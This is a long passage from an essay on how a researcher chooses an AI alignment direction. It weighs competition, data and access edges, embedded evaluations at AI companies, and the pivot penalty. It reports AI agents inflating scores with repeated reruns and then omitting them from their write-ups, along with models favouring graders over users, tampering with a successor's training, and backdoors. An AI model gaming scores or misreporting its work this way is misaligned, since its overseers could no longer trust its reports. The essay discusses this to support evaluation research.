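A researcher's capital matters even less if nobody else enters. Alice, Bob and Carol would each expect 20 − 5 − 4 = 11 from working on the problem alone. Carol would take two and a half times as long as Alice, but her time costs two-fifths as much, so the total cost is the same. In this model a weak researcher is at a disadvantage only when stronger ones compete, and so has good reason to look for problems they aren't working on. But Carol couldn't keep this problem to herself, because everyone knows about it and Alice would gain by joining.

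### Where nobody is racing

Several of the model's assumptions fit a neglected direction badly. Everyone in the model agrees that the problem is important, whereas people may be avoiding fraud records because they doubt that studying them is useful. The problem in the model is also certain to have a solution, so a scientist who joins never has a reason to stop before someone finds it. If the accountant's direction were unsound, she would never finish, and her opportunity cost would keep growing. She would have to treat each month without results as evidence against the direction and decide in advance how many such months to allow before stopping.

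The prize may also be too small. If it were 8 instead of 20, even a lone entrant would expect 8 − 5 − 4 = −1, so nobody would try, however much the rest of the world would gain. The project in Yudkowsky's toy model of academia stayed undone for the same reason.

Most importantly for the accountant, the basic version of the model rules out comparative advantage in how people use their time. Someone with twice the capital makes progress twice as fast but also gives up twice as much other work, so everyone gives up the same amount of other work per unit of progress. In the accountant's table, her colleague gives up two and a half times as much as she does. Bergstrom and colleagues extend the model to let opportunity costs per unit of capital vary. The people with the most capital still enter, but only under conditions that keep entry more rewarding for them than for anyone with less capital.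 The extensions they leave for future work include scientists who choose among several problems, uncertainty about difficulty, and credit that depends on how many others are trying.

The model therefore describes the popular direction better than the neglected one. The accountant can use it to see roughly what she would face if she joined the race, but for her own direction she has to go back to the two-person table and her estimate of p.

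### What the researcher gains and what the field gains

The table measures useful results and the race model measures rewards to the researcher, so they can lead to different choices even when the researcher has all the facts right.

Bob's decision is an example. If Alice works alone, she expects 11. When Bob joins, he gains 1 and she loses 5, so together they are worse off by 4, which is the cost of his joining. The rest of the world gains only because the answer arrives sooner, after an average of a third of a unit of time instead of half. If having the answer is worth less than 24 per unit of time, that gain is less than 4, and the field would be better off if Bob carried on with his ordinary work. If it is worth more than 57, the field would benefit even from Carol joining them, although she would lose by it. (Both thresholds ignore discounting and assume that society bears the same costs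 as the scientists.) So competition for credit can put too many people on a problem of moderate value and too few on an urgent one. A researcher who leaves a crowded direction to avoid the competition may therefore help the field if the problem is of moderate value, but harm it if the problem is urgent.

In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model competitive research and development and find that too many resources go to the areas with the highest returns, and that people tackle the good problems too soon. If research resembles this model, the average researcher should lean somewhat further from the popular direction than private rewards would lead them to.

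Risk creates a second gap. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, point out that the scientific community sees what researchers publish, but not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were. A researcher with no results may have been unlucky with a risky project or may have been lazy. Paying well for failed projects would reward both, so the community mostly rewards results. Researchers who want a secure living therefore choose safer projects than would advance science fastest. The community could change this by offering large enough rewards for major discoveries, but researchers' livelihoods would then be so risky that they would be worse off overall.

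Suppose the accountant's rewards follow her results, but each extra unit matters less to her the more she has, so that her satisfaction grows with the square root of what she produces. The popular direction gives her a satisfaction of √3, or about 1.73, for certain. The neglected one gives her √6, or about 2.45, with probability p. She would now want p to be at least 71 percent, although the field benefits on average from her moving if p is above 50 percent. If p is between those two figures, she would be sensible to stay where she is, and a funder who wanted her to move should offer her a salary that doesn't depend on the project's success.

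*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of biomedicine and chemistry, suggests that scientists pass up most chances of high-risk, high-impact work, though they take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations. Unusual strategies were more common in the most highly cited papers and in papers by winners of 137 prizes. This doesn't show that taking a risk is worthwhile on average, because people who took one and failed don't appear among the prize winners.

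Researchers may also misjudge their private rewards. Hill and Stein found that in structural biology the losing paper still got 44 percent of the citations that the two papers received between them, whereas in the race model the winner gets everything. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed estimated a 27 percent chance that a competitor would publish first after they had submitted their own paper, when the data implied about 3 percent. They also expected the losing paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, when the real penalty was 21 percent. A researcher who picks a neglected direction mainly for fear of losing a race may be giving up a lot to avoid a small risk, at least in fields where a second paper is useful as confirmation.

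A newcomer has more reason to worry about credit. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65 percent of the citations, but obscure laboratories received only 46 percent when they came first. The accountant could come first in a popular direction and still get less than half the citations. This counts against the popular direction if she is choosing for her career, but it doesn't affect how useful her results would be.

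### Whether neglect is a reason in itself

A direction gets no credit in these calculations just for being empty. Emptiness matters because nobody will duplicate the work, and sometimes because it is evidence about p.

In an online discussion of how to choose among approaches to alignment, one person suggested that a researcher with no particular preferences should look for relatively neglected directions. Another objected that studying the Bible for insights about alignment is also neglected. Even if the correct approach had so many researchers that one more would add little, that small contribution might still be worth more than a large one to an approach that was probably wrong.

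The first person answered that a direction counts as neglected only if it gets less effort than it would under a good distribution of everyone's effort, so an empty direction that deserves no effort isn't neglected. This resolves the Bible example, but the accountant still can't say how much effort fraud records deserve without first judging how likely they are to be useful. She has to make that judgment even if she has an edge, because she could be the best person alive at auditing the payroll system of a company that closed in 1994 without anyone needing the audit.

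The critic had also warned against choosing an approach mainly because it suits one's skills, since skill at an irrelevant approach produces nothing useful. Working at a disadvantage on something useful still helps, and retraining may be easier than people expect. The accountant's table supports both points. Her 6 units on fraud records are worth only 1.7 at a 29 percent chance of soundness. If training raised her output in the popular direction from 3 units to 5, fraud records would need an 83 percent chance of soundness to match it, up from 50 percent.

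However, the popular direction can also be wrong, and so far she has counted its 3 units as certain. If she gives it a 60 percent chance of being useful, those units are worth 1.8 on average, and fraud records need only a 30 percent chance to match them. This correction could be large if Wentworth is right that much of alignment has drifted towards problems that are easy to make progress on. She should be equally sceptical of both directions, because it is easy to examine an unfamiliar idea closely while taking a familiar one on trust.

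Both sides of the exchange agreed that a person's strengths and preferences should count when choosing among directions that are already plausible. The table shows how much they can matter. If the accountant gave fraud records a 40 percent chance of being sound and the popular direction a 60 percent chance, she would expect 2.4 units from fraud records and 1.8 from the popular direction, so she would do better in the direction she considered less likely to work. With the same estimates, her colleague would expect 3.2 and 6 units, and should stay with the popular direction.

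## Checking an edge in data, model access or skill

The accountant's estimate of 6 units a year on fraud records assumes that she has an edge. To check it, she needs to know what the edge lets her do, who else has it, how hard it would be for a rival to copy, and how long it will last. Alexei Andreev, who co-founded a cryptocurrency hedge fund, said in a talk on efficient markets that traders improve their systems every day, so today's prices reflect information that yesterday's did not. A researcher's edge also shrinks as others catch up, and how quickly depends a good deal on whether the edge is in data, model access or skill.

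### Data

The accountant has permission to use her 400 files, but she should check what that permission covers. It may let her read them for research but not paste them into a commercial AI model, which would send them to another company. She could avoid that by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on her own computer. If the files name people in the European Union, data-protection law generally forbids using them for a purpose incompatible with the original one, although it makes allowances for research. Because she can't share the files, other researchers will have to take her results partly on trust.

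The files also have to be relevant to the question. Fraudulent employees usually lie to keep money or a job, whereas an AI agent may misreport its work because its training rewarded reports that looked successful. She hopes to use the pattern that false reports are most precise where no second record exists. But an agent's actions nearly always leave a log, so the pattern can apply to agents only if they behave as though nobody will read the log.

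They do sometimes behave that way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes two AI agents that got stuck trying to invent a new training method. Both reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. In their write-ups, one agent mentioned the reruns only in passing and the other left them out. This is the kind of case the accountant wants to study, and Owen and Bye found it without any fraud files.

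Some organisations have data that bears more directly on the question than the accountant's. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something goes wrong, notes that a business using another company's model can have the prompts, the server logs and a trace of each agent's actions. A bank could therefore compare its agents' reports with their actions, without relying on an analogy to human fraud. If one of the accountant's clients uses agents, its logs might be more useful to her than all 400 files.

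A rival could also ask a language model to invent 400 fraud cases, probably in an afternoon. Synthetic cases might be good enough for test scenarios, but they would be poor evidence of how real employees misreport, because the model would be recombining what people have already published about fraud. The accountant can check her own edge by asking a model for fifty cases. If the invented employees are also most precise where no second record exists, the pattern is probably public knowledge, and she has learned little from her files that others don't know.

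Real files would cost a rival more, but perhaps not as much as she thinks. Suppose a comparable file takes five hours to find, clear and summarise, at $80 an hour. Collecting 400 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and cost $160,000. But if 60 files are enough to show the pattern, a rival could collect them in two months for $24,000. And once she publishes the pattern, other researchers can look for it in agents without needing any files.

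A data edge can be much harder to copy than this. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, look for misaligned behavior in its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will see transcripts from the run, versions of the model saved along the way, and the records of OpenAI's own monitoring. METR will search partly for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Another outside group would need a similar agreement, or its own training run on that scale, to do this project. OpenAI's staff have the same data, however, so METR's edge over them must come from its methods and its independence. Its edge over other outsiders will last until OpenAI lets them in too, or until newer runs make this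 one uninteresting.

Data for testing models can lose its value within months. Owen and Bye needed models whose training data did not include the human-invented method they were using as a comparison. Before they finished their write-up, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing that method and showed signs of having memorised it. If the accountant turns her cases into a test for AI agents and is allowed to publish any of them, she should keep some unpublished.

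### Levels of model access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access lets a researcher query a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access adds full view and control of them. The table places these levels between the released product and a place inside the company, and gives a question about misreporting that each level lets a researcher study.

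| Access | What a researcher can do | A question it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Released model only | Send queries, with the company's filters and usage limits in place | How often does the model claim to have run a test that it never ran? |
| Black-box, before release | Send queries, and sometimes read the raw reasoning or try versions from earlier in training | Does the reasoning show that the model knew its report was false? |
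| Grey-box | See some internal activity and the probability of each output; retrain the model on new data | Does a little retraining bring out false reporting that queries alone miss? |
| White-box | See and change all internal activity; retrain the model towards any objective | Does some internal signal separate honest reports from false ones, and does changing it change the report? |
| Inside the company | Examine training runs, internal-only models and monitoring records, and talk to staff | When in training did the false reports begin, and did the company's monitors catch them? |

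Each level of access also leaves some questions unanswerable. A researcher with only the released model may not be able to tell whether it lacks an ability or a filter is hiding it. Charnock and colleagues point out that queries can't efficiently cover everything a user might type, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. White-box access to a finished model avoids many of these problems, but it doesn't by itself show how training produced a behavior or what the company's own staff use the model for.

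Labels for model access are not standard. In *AI Forensics*, grey-box access means having the logs and prompts of a deployed system but not the model's internals, almost the reverse of what Charnock and colleagues mean by it. A researcher offered grey-box access should therefore ask for a list of what it includes.

The length of access also matters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had only about a week. They included the UK AI Security Institute, so even a government evaluator may get only a short time. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. A newcomer with a week of access and no finished tests would have hardly any edge.

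### What outsiders could get in 2026

Open-weight models give everyone white-box access for only the cost of hardware. Any competent group can therefore study most of the questions in the table's fourth row, so this access gives no group an edge. The main limitation is that findings from open-weight models may not hold for the newest closed ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most outside evaluations of closed models. Funding for individual researchers doesn't necessarily come with deeper access. OpenAI (2026) offered external fellows in its safety programme a monthly stipend, computing support, credits for querying its models and regular mentoring, but no access to internal systems. Other fellows get the same support, so the fellowship funds a project without making it harder to copy.

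A few organisations got much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. In November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

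The terms at OpenAI were tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will take no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, negotiated four months of access for a team of six. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to determine whether the models can act against users. Access that depends on one company's goodwill can shrink after the work has started, so a long project that relies on it needs a fallback.

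Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier joint studies with OpenAI. One found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. To see a trend like this, a researcher needs versions of the model from several points in its training, and the public normally gets only the last one. A rival could look for the same effect by training an open-weight model, which would be cheaper but wouldn't show whether the effect also appears in a leading company's own training.

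Employee-like access has no list price, but the planned spending of Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture suggests what it costs to compete at this level. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The accountant can't match that, but she could apply to work for an organisation that already has access.

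### What staff and outsiders can each do

Staff at an AI company can study a model long before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a new model internally, when the model might, for example, tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't investigate either kind of risk. If the accountant's main question were how false reporting develops during training, she would be competing with company staff who can observe it directly.

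Outsiders can publish a finding that embarrasses the company without asking anyone there for permission. They can also compare several companies' models more credibly. Staff can test a competitor's released model, but readers have good reason to doubt a ranking from one of the companies in it. Anthropic says that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

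Researchers who work inside a company give up some of this freedom. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part. These terms may be acceptable to someone who wants to make a company's models safer, because the company and its safety committee will still see the findings. They are worse for someone who wants to correct a mistake across the whole field, because other researchers can't build on unpublished results.

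To measure how often released agents misreport their work, the accountant needs only ordinary queries and a way to check what the agents did. She can test every company's agents and publish the results, but anyone else can too. Her edge would therefore have to come from her files or her skill.

### Skills that AI leaves scarce

A skill is an edge if the work needs it and few of the people who might do the work have it. Skills used to be slow to copy because they take years to learn. Goodfire, the fourth group working inside OpenAI, is there for its skill in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That price would have covered software and a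 working team as well as know-how, but it suggests OpenAI did not expect to reproduce them cheaply.

AI models are now acquiring some skills that used to take people decades. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem. Khanna and his co-authors write that an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, generated all the main ideas, and that they verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

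Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them for a new way to train a language model. They compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after they allowed for its slower training and excluded the lucky reruns, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

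Part of the difference may be that the algorithm came from a newer model. Owen and Bye did test GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, but apparently by remembering the human method, and it still did not match the original. The comparison is also uneven, since people hear about the algorithm because it worked, whereas Owen and Bye chose their task in advance and reported the failure. They also used a successful human result as their standard, which most human teams with the same budget might not have reached either.

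Still, the type of task probably explains a good deal. An expert or a proof-checking program can determine whether a proof is right. Testing a training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results, and someone has to judge which differences are real. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar split in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected their results. Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap entirely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

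We therefore expect the ability to produce proofs and code to lose value as an edge sooner than the ability to choose a good question, or to notice that a promising result is only noise. We are less sure about the skill of explaining results. After OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, Moshkovitz tried to read a proof of a conjecture she had worked towards for years. In messages that appear in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Someone who could explain it would have had a rare skill. But when she asked Astra for the proof's central claims, it assembled them from all over the paper, so this skill may not stay rare for long either. She thought mathematics might become heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

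The length of tasks that AI models can complete gives a rough estimate of how long a technical skill will stay scarce. METR measures this as the hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by spring 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, models would reach 40-hour tasks about eight months later, and tasks of a full working month after about a year and a half. So if the accountant's edge were being able to write, in a week, analysis software that others couldn't write at all, it would already be nearly gone. The estimate is crude because succeeding half the time is often not good enough, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that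 these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

She can make the estimate separately for each part of her project. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In a similar list for her project, building the test environment and running the agents might score 4, while deciding which second record would expose a false report might score 1. Only skill at the low-scoring tasks is likely to remain an edge for the length of the project. She also benefits as agents take over more of the engineering, because her weakness at it matters less and her machine-learning colleague loses some of his advantage.

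### How long the edge has to last

An edge that lasts six months does not justify a two-year project unless the early results keep their value. Suppose a company plans to release a large public collection of agent transcripts in six months, with a verified account of what each agent did. Until then, the accountant produces 6 units a year on fraud records if the direction is sound. Afterwards, other people can do most of what she does, and she adds only 1 unit a year. She would produce 3 units in the first six months and 1.5 in the remaining eighteen, for a total of 4.5. She would have produced 6 in the popular direction over the same two years, so the two-year project is a mistake even if she is certain the direction is sound.

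She would do better to work on fraud records for six months and then move to the popular direction, producing 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 units. As in the one-year comparison, this is worthwhile only if the direction is more likely than not to be sound.

Both totals assume that her early results stay useful. If other researchers repeated her studies with the public transcripts and hers lost half their value, the six-month plan would produce only 6 units, and she would gain nothing from it even if the direction were certain to be sound. Spending three months on setup would also cut the total to 6 units, because she would have only three productive months left. Delays can be longer than that. Applications for OpenAI's fellowship closed on 3 May and the programme began on 14 September, so someone who applied at the deadline with a six-month edge would have had less than two months of it left at the start.

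Now suppose her early results become more valuable when the transcripts appear. In the first six months she might build a method for spotting false reports. If other researchers adopt the method, she might still add 4 units a year afterwards because she knows it best. The two-year project would then produce 9 units if the direction is sound. If she had to commit to one plan at the start, she should choose the two years over the six months only if the direction had more than a 75 percent chance of being sound. But she can usually do better by waiting for the early results before deciding.

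AI research tools shorten both the project and the time an edge lasts. If agents halve the time a researcher needs, she can finish twice as much in six months. But if they also let a rival catch up in three months instead of six, she can finish no more than before while she still has the edge. Legal permission and access agreements probably won't speed up nearly as much, because they depend on clients, lawyers and company executives. An edge is therefore likely to last longer if a rival needs such permission to copy it than if the rival only needs to do more work.

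## Coming to a problem from another discipline

The accountant's training might give her an edge even without her files. Fraud examiners routinely check a claim against a second record, but few of them know that AI agents misreport their work. Many people who study agents know about the misreporting but have never learned how an examiner would investigate it. Seeing that the examiner's methods might help requires knowing about both, so an idea like this can go unpursued even in a field full of capable people.

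If 200 groups know the problem and 200 know the method, but only two know both, a researcher should count only those two as idle groups when she calculates the odds.

### Methods that waited for decades

The statistician Radford Neal disputed Li's view that research is an efficient market, citing cases from his own fields. One is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for working with probability distributions that are too complicated to calculate exactly. Physicists invented it in the early 1950s for systems of many interacting particles. They could work out how probable one arrangement was relative to another, but they couldn't add up the probabilities of all possible arrangements.

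The best-known version, the Metropolis method, avoids that sum by wandering among the arrangements. From the current arrangement x, it proposes a slightly different one, y, and moves there with probability

min(1, p(y) / p(x))

where p is the probability of an arrangement. It therefore always moves to a more probable arrangement and sometimes moves to a less probable one. Over a long run, the share of time it spends at each arrangement approaches that arrangement's probability. The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the total that nobody can calculate cancels out.

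Bayesian statisticians had the same difficulty. They multiply the prior probability of each possible answer by the probability of the data given that answer, and then have to divide by a total that is often impossible to calculate. The Metropolis method would have avoided the need for this total, but by Neal's account they did not adopt it until about 1990. A generalised version had appeared in the leading statistics journal *Biometrika* in 1970, and some engineers and computer scientists were using the method in the early 1980s.

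Neal thinks the idea was missed because nobody knew both what the physicists' methods could do and where Bayesian calculations got stuck, not because anyone had considered it and rejected it. Slow computers presumably explain part of the delay, although Neal says the methods of the 1950s would have worked directly on many Bayesian problems. The *Biometrika* paper is a reason not to assume that people in a field have considered everything in their own journals.

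Hamiltonian Monte Carlo spread slowly even after someone had made the connection to statistics. Physicists invented this faster sampling method in 1987. It treats the current point as a ball pushed across a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions, so the point can travel a long way before the method decides whether to accept or reject the move. Neal began using it for Bayesian neural networks in 1992. He showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods, gave conference talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis. Few other statisticians used it until after he wrote a review in 2010, and it is now part of widely used statistical software. A researcher who brings a good method into a field may need years to persuade others there to use it.

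Neal's remaining case did not require a second discipline. In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that messages can cross a noisy channel with almost no errors up to a certain rate, but his proof gave no practical way to do this. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes in 1963. These codes add checks that each cover only a few of a message's bits, so a receiver can work out which bits the noise has probably changed. For many years afterwards, textbooks said that practical codes would probably never get close to Shannon's limit. In 1996, David MacKay and Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes comes very close. Another family of codes had done about as well a few years earlier.

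Neal blames tunnel vision for this delay. People assumed they couldn't expect to do much better than the codes they already studied, and they could always publish another variation on those. The idea was in their own literature, so an insider who questioned the assumption could have picked it up.

All these methods eventually succeeded, and Neal played a part in each. They show that a good idea can be neglected for decades, but nobody keeps a list of the methods outsiders imported that turned out to be useless. To estimate her chances of success, the accountant would need a sample that includes those failures.

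### Problems that companies opened to everyone

InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, has run something closer to that experiment. It publishes other companies' research problems and pays a prize for solutions that meet their requirements. Jeppesen and Lakhani's *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009) studied 166 of these problems from the laboratories of 26 companies. The laboratories had already tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes over several years.

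Up to 80,000 registered scientists could see a summary of each problem. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem description, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. The companies judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them and accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or about 30 percent.

Some of the winners had unexpected backgrounds. One laboratory had an odd result in a toxicology study that the specialists it consulted, inside and outside the company, could not explain. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her own field. Another company wanted a way to deliver a substance using a food-grade polymer. It received four different winning solutions, from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

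To find out whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani asked everyone who had submitted a solution to rate how far the problem was from their field of expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. They found that each step away from a person's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, after controlling for hours spent, familiarity with similar problems and who had chosen to submit.

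The study is weak evidence that distance helps. The plain correlation between distance and winning was only 0.088, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The effect was significant at the usual 5 percent level in the full model, but not when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. The study is better evidence that coming from another field did little harm.

The outsiders were also still fairly close to their own fields. The average rating was 2.9, where 4 meant the boundary of a person's field. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success would fall again at greater distances, but people who felt that far away may never have submitted anything.

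Such self-selection limits what the accountant can conclude. About 93 percent of the people who opened a full statement submitted nothing, presumably in many cases because they saw that they had nothing to offer. The results for women fit this explanation. Women who opened a statement were less likely than men to submit a solution, but those who did were more likely to win, perhaps because they entered only when they were confident. (Only seven of the winners who answered the survey were women.)

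InnoCentive's staff also did much of the work that an outsider would normally have to do. They helped each company write a two- or three-page statement that scientists from many fields could understand, with criteria for success and a deadline. An entrant didn't have to discover the problem, judge whether it mattered or persuade anyone to look at the answer. Neal had to do all three for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and persuading people took him most of two decades.

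Companies usually brought a problem to InnoCentive only after their own people had tried the standard tools and failed, so the sample favors problems that need an unusual tool. Nobody has filtered neglected directions in alignment this way. The standard tools may work well on some of them, and on those an outsider has no advantage.

### The pivot penalty

Evidence from ordinary research is much less favorable to outsiders. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2025, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents.

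They measure distance by the journals a researcher cites. One list of numbers, R, counts how often the researcher's papers from the previous three years cite each journal. A second list, R′, does the same for the new paper. The size of the pivot is

1 − (R′ · R) / (‖R′‖ ‖R‖)

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a researcher's recent papers cite journal A eight times and journal B six times. A new paper that cites A four times, B three times and an unfamiliar journal C five times has a pivot of 0.29. If it cites C twenty times instead, the pivot is 0.76. For patents, they use the technology codes of the earlier patents that an inventor cites.

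They then count a paper or patent as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 percent for its field and year. The table compares the smallest pivots with the largest.

| Comparison | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate among papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Hit rate compared with the same researcher's other papers | 2.1 points higher | 1.8 points lower |
| Hit rate among patents | 8.0% | 3.8% |

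The middle row matters most because it compares each researcher's papers with one another. This removes any fixed differences, such as general ability, between people who make large pivots and people who don't, and about three-quarters of the gap remains.

The pattern appears in 93 percent of the 154 fields they studied, and it has become steeper over five decades. It persists regardless of career stage, team size, funding or whether the author works with new collaborators. Reputation explains only part of it, since the penalty is still about 72 percent as steep when they compare papers by the same person in the same journal.

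Hill and colleagues found that large pivots are even rarer among the top 0.1 percent of papers than among ordinary hits, the opposite of what one might expect if large pivots failed more often but occasionally succeeded spectacularly.

A researcher may also change direction because earlier work was going badly, so "The pivot penalty in research" examines events outside the researcher's control. It compares 146,744 people who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar people who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Relative to the second group, the first group's average pivot rose by 2.5 percentage points after the retraction and its hit rate fell by 0.4 points. For people who had relied on the retracted paper repeatedly, the changes were 3.7 and 0.7 points. This supports the view that pivoting itself lowers the hit rate, but a retraction can also damage a research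 programme directly by removing a result that later work depended on.

The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to an urgent subject. COVID papers in 2020 had a median pivot of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. They appeared in more prominent journals on average, but journal prominence still fell as pivots grew. The 45 percent of COVID papers with the largest pivots did worse than other papers with median or smaller pivots. Working on an urgent subject therefore didn't make up for distance from one's own expertise.

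### What citations miss

A hit rate based on citations measures how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, which isn't the same as how useful it is. For many years, citations would have greatly understated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's importance to statistics. Hill and colleagues tried several citation periods, but few studies could cover the time that method took to spread.

Citations may also undervalue work that replaces what came before. Bibliometric researchers usually call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a 2026 inventory of studies, reports that highly disruptive papers are increasingly likely to miss out on high citation counts. It also summarises Yang (2025), *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, which studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers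 and found that an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made papers 39 percent more likely to be disruptive.

That result is about disruption and does not show that switching makes work more novel. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that across 41 million papers, those that draw on more novel sources tend to be less disruptive. A novel paper often extends an established idea into another topic, while a disruptive one replaces an established idea within its own topic. A researcher who moves might do either, so someone judging the move should decide in advance which they hope for.

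The objection to citations has limited force, because Hill and colleagues found penalties in other measures too. Papers with the largest pivots were 43 percent less likely than those with the smallest to be cited in a patent. Hill and colleagues also estimated the market value of patents from how the owner's share price moved when the patent was granted, which reflects the judgment of investors, who don't care whether an inventor belongs to the right academic community. By that measure, patents with the largest pivots were worth 29 percent less.

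### Taking a tool along

The two sets of findings are compatible because outsiders can bring existing solutions and methods to a new problem. Almost three-quarters of InnoCentive's winners said they had based their solutions partly or wholly on ones that they or others had already developed. The crystallographer applied a method she knew well to a problem someone else had defined. She would have been in a much worse position had she given up crystallography to look for a good research question in toxicology.

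The pivot measure reflects this difference because it compares a paper with its author's own past work and ignores how far the author is from the problem's field. A crystallographer whose toxicology paper still cites mostly crystallography journals gets a fairly low score, while one who retrains as a toxicologist gets a high score. Hill and colleagues also found that papers with large pivots tend to combine sources in unusual ways but lack a base of conventional combinations. Their authors had new ideas but not enough expertise to use them, and InnoCentive's problem statements supplied some of that missing expertise.

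The studies also apply to different people's decisions. A company with an unsolved problem needs only one good solution, so it gains from inviting hundreds of outsiders even if nearly all fail. Each outsider has to consider their own chance of success, which was about 6 percent among people who submitted to InnoCentive. A funder who can support many unusual projects is closer to the company's position, while the accountant is closer to the outsider's.

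The penalty for changing fields may shrink over time. *Become a better you* (2021) found that among more than 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction most between the earlier and later parts of their careers tended to gain most in citations. Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields* points out that this doesn't establish cause, since the study left out factors such as whether the new field was growing. The 2021 study also compares long stretches of a career, whereas Hill and colleagues compare a paper with its author's work from the previous three years. Researchers could easily do worse while moving and better once settled. However, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that scientists who switched often during their first twelve years published less and received fewer citations per paper.

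Staying with the same work can also put researchers at a disadvantage, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning after deep learning transformed it, and found that researchers who kept to their old topics received fewer citations than others who published on the same topic, in the same year and at the same venue.

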